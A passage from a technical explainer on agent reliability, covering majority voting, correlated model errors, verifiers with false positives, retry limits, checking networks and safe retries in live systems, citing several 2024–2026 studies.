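The correct answer was often among the 30 samples, but voting rarely selected it. Selecting it requires a checker, which the next section covers. Fortuna and Bertalanič also predicted the result of each vote from how often the model gave each answer. Their predictions were off by half a point on average, which is good evidence that votes settle on the most common answer.

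These small gains are consistent with the results for self-consistency, because the models were prompted to answer first and explain afterward. Two models reasoned first anyway and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting over 30 samples, while the others changed by at most one point. Voting seems to help more when each sample contains its own reasoning. In a test with one model, raising the temperature made a correct answer more likely to appear among the 30 samples, but the accuracy of the vote stayed the same because the additional answers were spread over many wrong ones.

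The agents also read one another's answers and revised their own. With five agents, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34% to 62%. But an agent gained 26.5 points with one partner and 26.6 with 29, so the number of partners hardly mattered. The improvement probably came mostly from a second chance to reason, although the researchers didn't test agents revising alone.

### A million steps without an error

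Voting worked much better in the experiment by Meyerson and colleagues. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to solve the whole puzzle in one go usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

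MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and each call produced only one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. No prompt included a long record of earlier moves, so MAKER avoided the problem Sinha and colleagues found, in which past mistakes make new ones more likely.

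For each move, MAKER kept sampling until one answer had k more votes than any other. In the worst case, all wrong votes go to the same answer. Let p be the probability of a correct vote, and take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer ahead by k. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(w+k)(1 − p)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w(1 − p)^(w+k). The first probability is larger by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever the value of w. The odds that the correct answer wins are therefore p^k to (1 − p)^k, which gives

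P(correct) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million votes. The puzzle has about a million steps, so the whole task succeeds 34% of the time. With k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million votes and the task succeeds 99% of the time.

This rule is more efficient than a vote with a fixed number of copies because it makes extra calls only on moves where the answers disagree. At p = 0.99, getting a lead of three takes 3.06 calls on average. A fixed vote of three uses three calls but fails almost 300 times as often. The table shows what the formula requires for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

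| Error rate per call | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 13 | 22 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

Raising k, the required lead in votes, by one multiplies the error rate of each move by roughly the model's error rate on a single sample. The lead needed to keep the whole task reliable therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as does the bundle size in von Neumann's multiplexing.

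The cost depends heavily on how much work each call does. Two long sequences of moves rarely match exactly unless both are correct. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at a 1% error rate per move, giving each call 100 moves would double the total cost, and giving it 1,000 would multiply the cost by about 17,000.

Before the full run, the researchers measured several models' error rates on a random sample of moves and estimated what the run would cost with each. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost among the proprietary models. For GPT-4.1-mini, k = 3 was enough to reach the 95% target, which implies an error rate below about 0.36%. The full run solved the puzzle without a wrong move. It would also have succeeded under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes.

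### Errors that repeat

The formula assumes that every step is equally difficult and that votes on the same step are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and no step was wrong in both runs. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, so most errors probably do not repeat. But the check covered only 1% of the steps, and one wrong step can ruin the whole solution. If the model is right only 60% of the time on some step, a vote with k = 3 picks the wrong answer 23% of the time.

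The full run did contain repeated errors. If the votes had been independent, the first two would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long answer, the model tried to move a disk from underneath another, then kept contradicting itself until it ran out of space.

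MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and sampled again. Long answers were rare, so this hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps.

Even so, step 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model read this list from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk and put disk 13 on it. Two of these answers contained the same illegal move but different new positions, so MAKER counted them separately. If they had matched, their shared answer would have had more votes against the correct one. The researchers drew more samples after the vote had ended, and the correct answer's lead continued to grow.

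### Why voting suited the puzzle

Three features of the task made this result possible:

- The prompt supplied a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the model only had to carry it out.
- Each move had one correct result in a fixed format, so a program could compare answers exactly.
- There was apparently no step on which the model was usually wrong, at least once MAKER had discarded the suspicious answers.

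The researchers could also calculate the correct answer to every step in advance, which let them measure the error rate and choose k before paying for the full run. They acknowledged that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test reliability over many steps. An agent planning a project or investigating a bug may have none of these advantages.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents break multiplication problems into parts themselves, voting on how to divide each problem and on the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This suggests that voting can also help with planning, although arithmetic still has exact answers that are easy to compare.

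### Assuming independence

Patel and colleagues claim a similar gain in reliability for business tasks such as checking invoices and routing support tickets. Their Six Sigma Agent divides a task into small actions and runs each one five times, using cheap models from different companies. A program groups similar answers and chooses the answer from the largest group. If the vote is close, the system takes more samples, up to 13 in total. They report that this reduces the error rate from 5% to 3.4 per million, the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing.

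The analysis assumes that errors are independent, that each model is right more than half the time, and that wrong answers rarely coincide. According to an appendix, the error figures come directly from the binomial formula, so 3.4 per million appears to be a calculation rather than a count of actual mistakes. For 13 votes, however, the formula gives about one per million. It also doesn't match the agent's procedure, which takes more samples only when the vote is close. Under the same assumptions, at least four of the first five answers would be wrong about 30 times in a million, and if those wrong answers matched, the agent would accept the wrong answer without sampling further.

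Some of the paper's other results also conflict with its assumptions. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, two or more of the first five would be wrong on about 2% of actions. In the tests, 11% of actions needed extra samples, which suggests that some actions were much harder than others.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different families. By their formula for correlated errors, the failure rate is at least 0.08 × 0.05, or 4,000 per million. Like βε in the beta-factor model, this is a floor that more votes can't lower. A failure rate at this floor would still be about 12 times lower than that of a single cheap model, but more than 1,000 times higher than the rate Patel and colleagues claim.

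### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, they compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

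Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for shared company and architecture. A designer who picks the best models for a panel may therefore also pick models whose errors are more closely related.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike, since they would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw signs of this in a test of numerical estimates. The correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41 when the researchers removed questions whose reference answers seemed implausible.

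Shared errors also distort the grades that models give other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was mistaken. Anyone who uses a model to choose the members of a panel may therefore favor models that share its mistakes.

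*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, then had all the models vote.

| Colombian law questions | Right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The vote did worse than any of the four best models. If the models had failed independently, a majority of them would have been right about 98% of the time. But on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. With that split, the correct answer needs about 47% of the votes to win, compared with just over a quarter if the wrong votes were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

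Manrique and colleagues conclude that higher reliability has to come from better models or from giving models authoritative sources, not from consensus. Their result supports this for an equal vote among all 15 models, several of which were weak, but does not show how a vote among only the strongest models would do. Some of the shared errors came from the test itself. Of the ten hardest questions, two depended on a document the models had not received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

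### When a mixed panel helps

The vote on Colombian law still made over a third fewer errors than the average model. Voting can therefore help a user who has several models but doesn't know which is best for the task. If the user does know, adding weaker models to an equal vote can make the result worse, even when the models' errors are independent.

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. On questions with two possible answers, a majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than using the best model alone. The two weaker models change the result only when they both disagree with the strong one. Overruling it improves accuracy only if the product of their odds of being right is greater than the strong model's odds. The strong model's odds are 9 to 1, so two equally accurate weaker models would each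 need odds above 3 to 1, which means being right more than 75% of the time.

A weighted vote can reduce this problem. If errors are independent and there are two possible answers, the best weight for a model that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The 90% model gets a weight of 2.2 and a 70% model gets 0.85, so it takes three 70% models giving the same answer to outweigh the 90% model.

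Fortuna and Bertalanič searched their eight strongest models for the best panel of five with equal votes. They chose the panel using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The panel was right 83.2% of the time, above its members' average of 61.0% but below its strongest member's 86.8%. Its effective number of votes was only about two.

Mixed panels did better on numerical estimates, where the researchers averaged the answers instead of voting. If one model's estimate is ten times too high and another's is ten times too low, their geometric mean is correct. Voting can't cancel errors this way, because the result is always an answer that one of the models gave.

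One test used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The averaged estimates of five small models from different developers were off by a factor of about 28, compared with 63 for the best single model. Averaging repeated estimates from one model reduced its error by only about 6%, because most of the error on each question was the same every time. The reference answers were questionable for about a quarter of the problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

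### Choosing the members

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied how to choose a panel of models when a user can afford only a few calls per question. They proved that if errors on true-or-false questions are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, another accurate model may add little because it repeats the panel's mistakes.

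To represent this, they gave each model a hidden score on each question:

score = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ

U is shared by all the models and reflects how easy the question is, while ξ is separate for each model. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A model gets the question wrong if its hidden score falls below a threshold set by its average error rate ε. ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, not the correlation between errors used earlier.

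With a very large number of equally accurate models, the separate parts average out. The majority is wrong whenever √ρ · U is below the threshold, which gives a minimum error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At ρ = 0.55, the average among 12 models that the researchers tested on medical questions, models that are wrong 20% of the time can't get below 12.8% by voting. Models that are wrong 1% of the time can reach 0.09%. Unlimited voting would add about one nine for the better models but only a fifth of a nine for the weaker ones.

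The researchers then developed a selection method that starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information. On the medical questions, it first chose two OpenAI models, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, and then added strong models from three other companies. Choosing by accuracy alone filled the first four places with OpenAI models, whose hidden scores had correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 with each other. The correlations between models from different companies were about 0.4 to 0.5.

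Choosing models only for how much their answers differed did not work well either. A method that penalized every similarity between models' answers soon added models that were right only about two thirds of the time, and its error rate never fell much below 17.3%. The five models chosen by Turkmen and colleagues' method were together wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for models chosen by accuracy alone. GPT-5-chat by itself was wrong 16.9% of the time in one of the runs, so calling five models was only slightly more accurate than calling one.

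This approach also needs questions with known answers so the designer can measure how the models' errors overlap. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of their data for this and for learning how to interpret each combination of answers. With 12 models there are 4,096 possible combinations, many too rare to learn from, and the full panel did worse than a smaller one. A designer who has questions with known answers can start with the most accurate model, add strong models from other families, and keep the panel only if it beats its best member on questions not used to select it.

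## Verifiers and retries in agents

A verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the agent tries again after a rejection. The right answer therefore no longer has to be the most common one, as it does in a vote, because one correct attempt is enough. If each attempt is right with probability p, the attempts are independent and the verifier never errs, then k attempts all fail with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

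A model that is right 30% of the time would succeed within ten attempts 97% of the time. Each attempt adds −log₁₀(1 − p) nines of reliability, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Adding one nine therefore takes about six and a half attempts at p = 0.3 but only one at p = 0.9.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how much a verifier could add to repeated sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 128 math problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right on 98% of the problems, but a majority vote was right on only about 43%.

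### One success or every success

Researchers use two measures of repeated attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. For independent attempts with the same p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 0.9, then over k = 8 attempts the chance of at least one success (pass@k) is 99.999999%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^k) is 43%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for someone looking for a proof, who can check each attempt and keep one that works. If a company's agent handles eight refunds with nobody checking the results, all eight have to be right, so the relevant measure is pass^k.

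According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. It can be so much higher because tasks differ in difficulty. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, pass@k and pass^k are both 90% for every k. Variation in difficulty raises pass^k and lowers pass@k compared with the formulas for a single p.

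Newer agents still often fail to repeat their successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks in which their actions change the system's state. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) but only 18% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58%, but second on pass^20, with 47%, so the best agent for occasional success may not be the best for repeated use.

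### Why later attempts help less

Retries help less than (1 − p)ᵏ predicts because nearly every attempt fails on some tasks, just as some inputs are hard for every copy of a program. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the math problems correctly 27% of the time on average. At that rate, the formula predicts a correct answer within ten attempts on 96% of problems, but Iyengar calculated 61% from the success rates on individual problems. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

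Current models have the same difficulty on some tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal on one group of tasks. On each task, it therefore succeeded in all three attempts or in none, so retries would have added nothing. Switching to another agent may not help either. All 175 agent systems that Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

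*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how variation in task difficulty affects the number of attempts needed for higher reliability. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts often falls as k^(−α), with α commonly below 1. Each added nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, then takes 10^(1/α) times as many attempts, or 100 times as many at α = 0.5. If all tasks were equally hard, each nine would take only a fixed number of extra attempts.

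A failed attempt is also evidence that the task is hard, so another attempt at it is less likely to succeed than a first attempt at a new task. When many tasks share one budget, Meir and colleagues therefore recommend trying every unsolved task once before retrying any. They prove that no other way of distributing independent attempts solves more tasks on average.

### The limit set by false positives

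Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f. One attempt gives an accepted right answer with probability pt and a false positive with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

After a rejection, the next attempt has the same two probabilities, so this share stays the same however many retries the agent makes. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, the chance of returning a right answer within k attempts is

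(pt/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ]

Retries bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave the first unchanged. With p = 0.3, t = 1 and f = 0.1, ten attempts give a success rate of 80%, and an unlimited number gives 81%. The table shows this upper limit for verifiers that accept every right answer.

| Chance that one attempt is right | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98.1% |
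| 30% | 81% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.89% | 99.99% |

The limit is easier to understand as odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies them by t/f. Reaching 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1. A component with p = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1, so the verifier must multiply the odds by 111, which requires f/t below about 0.009. At p = 0.3, f/t must be below about 0.0004. Once answers are mostly right, each further nine requires either a tenfold higher t/f or a roughly tenfold lower failure probability for the component.

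In the 100-step task, where each step is right 99% of the time, a checker that accepts every correct step (t = 1) and 1% of wrong ones (f = 0.01) leaves an error in about one step in 10,000, so the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong steps (f = 0.1), the task succeeds 90% of the time.

Rejecting correct answers does less harm when the agent can try again. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that verifiers for math benchmarks often recognize only some of the valid answers. If t is 0.5, the agent needs more attempts but can still succeed, unless the verifier rejects every correct answer to that task. With only one attempt, the agent fails the task if the verifier rejects its correct answer. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of issues without a verifier and 25.1% with one, because the verifier rejected some good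 fixes.

### Tests that miss mistakes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) described this limit two years before Iyengar. The researchers used the unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the verifier. These tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The researchers then ran the accepted programs on the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find the false positives, incorrect programs that had passed the original tests.

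In one task, a model had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its program also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the larger test sets than those written by stronger models. For some weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries with those tests could bring these models up to GPT-4o's level.

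Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by false positives. A correct program earned one point, an incorrect program that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and finding no acceptable program scored zero. Even with free computing, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. With a four-point penalty, it was five or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

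The exact numbers may not apply to newer models or other tasks. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and for some models the best retry limit was much higher when errors did little harm. The researchers couldn't explain why these models differed. But a ceiling exists for any model or benchmark whenever p is below 1 and f is above zero.

Iyengar found that f was higher for stronger models on HumanEval, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because f is the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for tests to catch. Its accepted answers can still be right more often despite the higher f. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, 88% of accepted answers are right, while with p = 0.9 and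 f = 0.31, 97% are. Because f varies with the model, a designer who changes the model has to measure the verifier again.

### Answers accepted after many failures

When tasks differ in difficulty, answers that a verifier accepts after many attempts are less likely to be correct than those it accepts after a few. Easy tasks tend to succeed within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where more of the answers are wrong.

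Stroebl and colleagues illustrated this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows what these figures imply for each attempt. Its two middle columns are shares of all tasks.

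| Attempt | Verifier accepts a right answer | Verifier accepts a wrong answer | Wrong share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

If a false positive does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the agent should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does more than about five times as much, the agent shouldn't try at all.

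In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in math solutions they were collecting to train models. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took before the verifier accepted a solution, then had human experts and two language models check a sample of the accepted solutions.

| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
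|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DS-R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-IT | 7% | 10% | 13% |

The experts judged almost half of the solutions that took five to eight attempts to be wrong. In all three sets of judgments, the share of wrong solutions rises with the number of attempts, but the models found far fewer errors than the experts did. Rao and colleagues suspect that allowing many attempts selects for lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning leads to the right final answer. An agent should therefore keep a record of its rejected attempts. After several rejections, it could apply a stricter check or pass the task to a person.

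### When the verifier shares the mistake

The formula allows for false positives but assumes that f is the same for every wrong answer. An agent often uses the same model to write a program and to write its tests. If the model misunderstands the task, both may contain the same mistake, and f may be close to 1 for the errors the model tends to make.

*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a false statement to the descriptions of programming tasks while leaving the required function and the hidden tests unchanged. For example, if the false statement says that a list is always sorted, a model might write a program that works only for sorted lists, then test it only on sorted lists.

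Researchers had five models each write 64 programs per task, then used model-written tests to choose one. Adding a false statement reduced the share of tests that included an input contradicting it by 9.6 to 18.9 percentage points in the three models they measured. Adding an irrelevant but true statement had little effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

For Qwen-32B on HumanEval+, the false statement lowered the share of tasks with at least one correct program from 91% to 84%. The share for which the agent chose a correct program fell further, from 86% to 72%, so the agent more often chose an incorrect program despite having a correct one. When He and colleagues removed the false statement only from the instructions for writing tests, the agent made this mistake less often.

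Adding more tests or programs recovered little of the loss, because the final choice still depended on the same flawed tests. Evidence from a separate source, such as a check that doesn't rely on the false statement, recovered more. The researchers planted these misunderstandings, so the experiment doesn't show how often they arise in ordinary work.

### What each kind of verifier can miss

A proof checker tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as having no false positives, so an agent could keep trying indefinitely without lowering the reliability of the accepted proofs. The checker can run out of time on a valid proof. It also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended, so it can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

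Unit tests take little compute and give repeatable results, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Some of the false positives that Stroebl and colleagues examined were programs that failed on an empty list, and others were too slow on large inputs. Passing a test is much stronger evidence that a program is correct if the test's inputs include the unusual cases on which programs tend to fail.

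Model judges can assess work that has no mechanical test, such as a summary or a plan, but they may accept a convincing mistake. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a set of math problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.8. Asking more judges barely helped, because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and a majority vote over nine calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points over one call.

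People can notice that an agent has misunderstood the request. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, experts found about two to four times as many false positives as the model judges did. But people are slow and expensive, and a reviewer who faces a long series of plausible results may stop reading them closely.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) proposes combining a cheap verifier with an expensive one. The cheap verifier accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the uncertain ones to the expensive verifier. The expensive verifier also checks a small random sample of the answers that the cheap one accepted. Without these audits, an overly lenient cheap verifier could keep accepting wrong answers undetected. The paper's guarantees assume that the expensive verifier is always right, which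 may not hold when that verifier is a person.

Confirming that a verifier is good takes many examples. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate f is below 0.009, a tester needs to run it on about 330 wrong answers and find that it accepts none of them. A component that is right 90% of the time needs about 3,300 attempts to produce that many wrong answers.

### Networks of checking agents

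Several agents can check overlapping parts of a task, much as parity checks cover overlapping groups of bits. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyzes such networks using the theory of low-density parity-check codes, which use many checks, each covering only a few bits.

One multi-agent design divides a task into claims that are either right or wrong, such as the steps of a proof. One agent assesses each claim, and other agents check whether all the claims in a small group are right. If a check passes, every claim in its group is right. If it fails, it identifies the wrong claim only when the agents already know that all the others in the group are right. An agent may also give no answer, a check may time out, or a message may get lost.

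Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic mistake in step 3. The agents for steps 1 and 2 confirm their steps, while those for steps 3 and 4 give no answer. Three checks cover different groups:

- The check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is right.
- The check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are right, step 3 must be wrong.
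- The check on steps 2, 3 and 4 times out, but the agents no longer need it.

The agents have found the mistake even though none of them assessed step 3 directly. If the agent for step 2 had also given no answer, the agents could not have told from the failed check whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong. More rounds of messages wouldn't help, because no available check separates the two steps. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that adding suitable overlapping checks can remove all such unresolved groups up to a chosen size.

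Large networks also have a threshold for how many claims can start without an answer. In one example with parity checks, each claim belongs to three checks and each check covers six claims. If no checks or messages fail, the agents can resolve almost every claim as long as fewer than about 43% start unanswered. When 40% start unanswered, losing 10% of messages leaves 33% of claims unresolved, while losing 10% of check results leaves 15%. Making communication more reliable would therefore help this network more than making the checks more reliable.

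These results assume that every check is sound, meaning it may give no result but never approves a wrong claim (f = 0). Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik define a claim as right if it meets the verifier's standard, so a program that passes incomplete tests counts as right even if it has a bug. Their theory suits proof checkers best, and it leaves out confident mistakes and failures with a common cause. They tested their equations in simulations but did not measure the reliability of real agents.

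### Retrying in a live system

The calculations for retries assume that a failed attempt changes nothing. In a live system, an agent may have changed a file, booked a flight or sent an email before it fails. To retry safely, it must detect the failure, restore the earlier state, and choose an action that does no harm if repeated.

An agent's report that it succeeded is weak evidence, so the agent can check the result directly. After changing a customer's address, for example, it can read the record again to confirm that the new address is there. To avoid leaving a failed change in place, it can save a copy of a file before editing it, or group several database changes so that they all take effect or none do. Sinha and colleagues found that past mistakes in an agent's record of the conversation can lead to new ones, so restoring that record to an earlier state may also matter.

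Repeating an action can be dangerous even when the agent handles the rest of the retry correctly. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to pay a supplier $500 and gets no reply. The agent can't tell whether the request never arrived or the service made the payment and its reply got lost.

If 1% of 10,000 payment requests get no reply, the status of 100 payments is uncertain. If half of those payments went through, repeating all 100 requests would pay 50 suppliers twice, at a cost of $25,000, while repeating none would leave the other 50 suppliers unpaid.

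A unique payment number can prevent a retry from paying twice if the service supports it. The agent sends the same number with its first request and any retry. If the service has already made a payment with that number, it returns the earlier result without paying again. Engineers call such an action idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once.

The agent must save the payment number before it sends the first request. Otherwise, it might crash, restart with a new number and pay again. It's better to base the payment number on the invoice number than on only the supplier and amount, because a supplier can send two invoices for $500. If the service doesn't support payment numbers, the agent can look for the payment in the account's records before retrying, though it may have to wait for a recent payment to appear there.

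An agent may be able to fix a double payment with a refund, but it can't undo sending a confidential email. It should therefore write and check drafts until one passes, then send that one. Some wrong messages will still be sent because the verifier accepts some wrong drafts. If drafts are right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts every right draft and 10% of wrong ones, about 1.1% of sent messages will be wrong, however many drafts the agent writes.

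## Stronger models as better components

In the email example, 1.1% of sent messages are wrong when the model's drafts are right 90% of the time. A stronger model whose drafts are right 99% of the time would cut this to 0.1% with the same verifier. A designer can therefore make an agent more reliable by replacing its model instead of adding votes, checks or retries.

### How small gains lengthen tasks

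When an agent has the same chance of failing at every step, halving that chance doubles the length of the longest task it can complete at a given success rate. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 69-step task half the time. At the same success rate, it can complete 138 steps with 99.5% accuracy and 277 with 99.75%. The second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first, so a test of single steps would show progress slowing even though task length keeps doubling. Sinha and colleagues call this the illusion of diminishing returns.

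In their running-total task, larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones. The benefit of size didn't seem to shrink as models grew, but the researchers had at most four sizes from any one model family and did not try to fit a scaling law.

They also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning first, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. The table shows results for reasoning models from 2025 and the error rate per addition that each result would imply if the rate were constant.

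| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

When a model's past mistakes lead to new ones, lowering its error rate also prevents some later mistakes, because fewer errors enter the record of earlier turns. Size alone did not remove this effect. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns if their record was correct, but got worse as Sinha and colleagues planted more errors in it. They also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures followed a similar pattern. That estimate is rough, since it is often unclear which step of a real task went wrong.

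Changing the agent's design can help too. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, but this works only when those turns contain everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. The checks contained mistakes and used up the space available for the conversation.

Sinha and colleagues then compared voting with reasoning, using about the same number of tokens for each. They had Gemma3 12B either reason before each answer or answer directly many times and take a vote. Voting helped slightly, but it did not match a larger model that answered directly, and reasoning did much better than either. Larger models may do better because they contain redundant internal circuits whose errors partly cancel. If so, voting on finished answers does not reproduce that benefit.

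### Is the error rate constant?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon in the same way. If the chance of failure per minute of human work is constant, the two horizons have a fixed ratio:

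ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1

The measured gap is wider. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. The ratio was between four and six for the earlier models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR obtains both horizons from a fitted curve in which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling, which implies a ratio of five. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a newer set of tasks, and most fell within the old margins of error.

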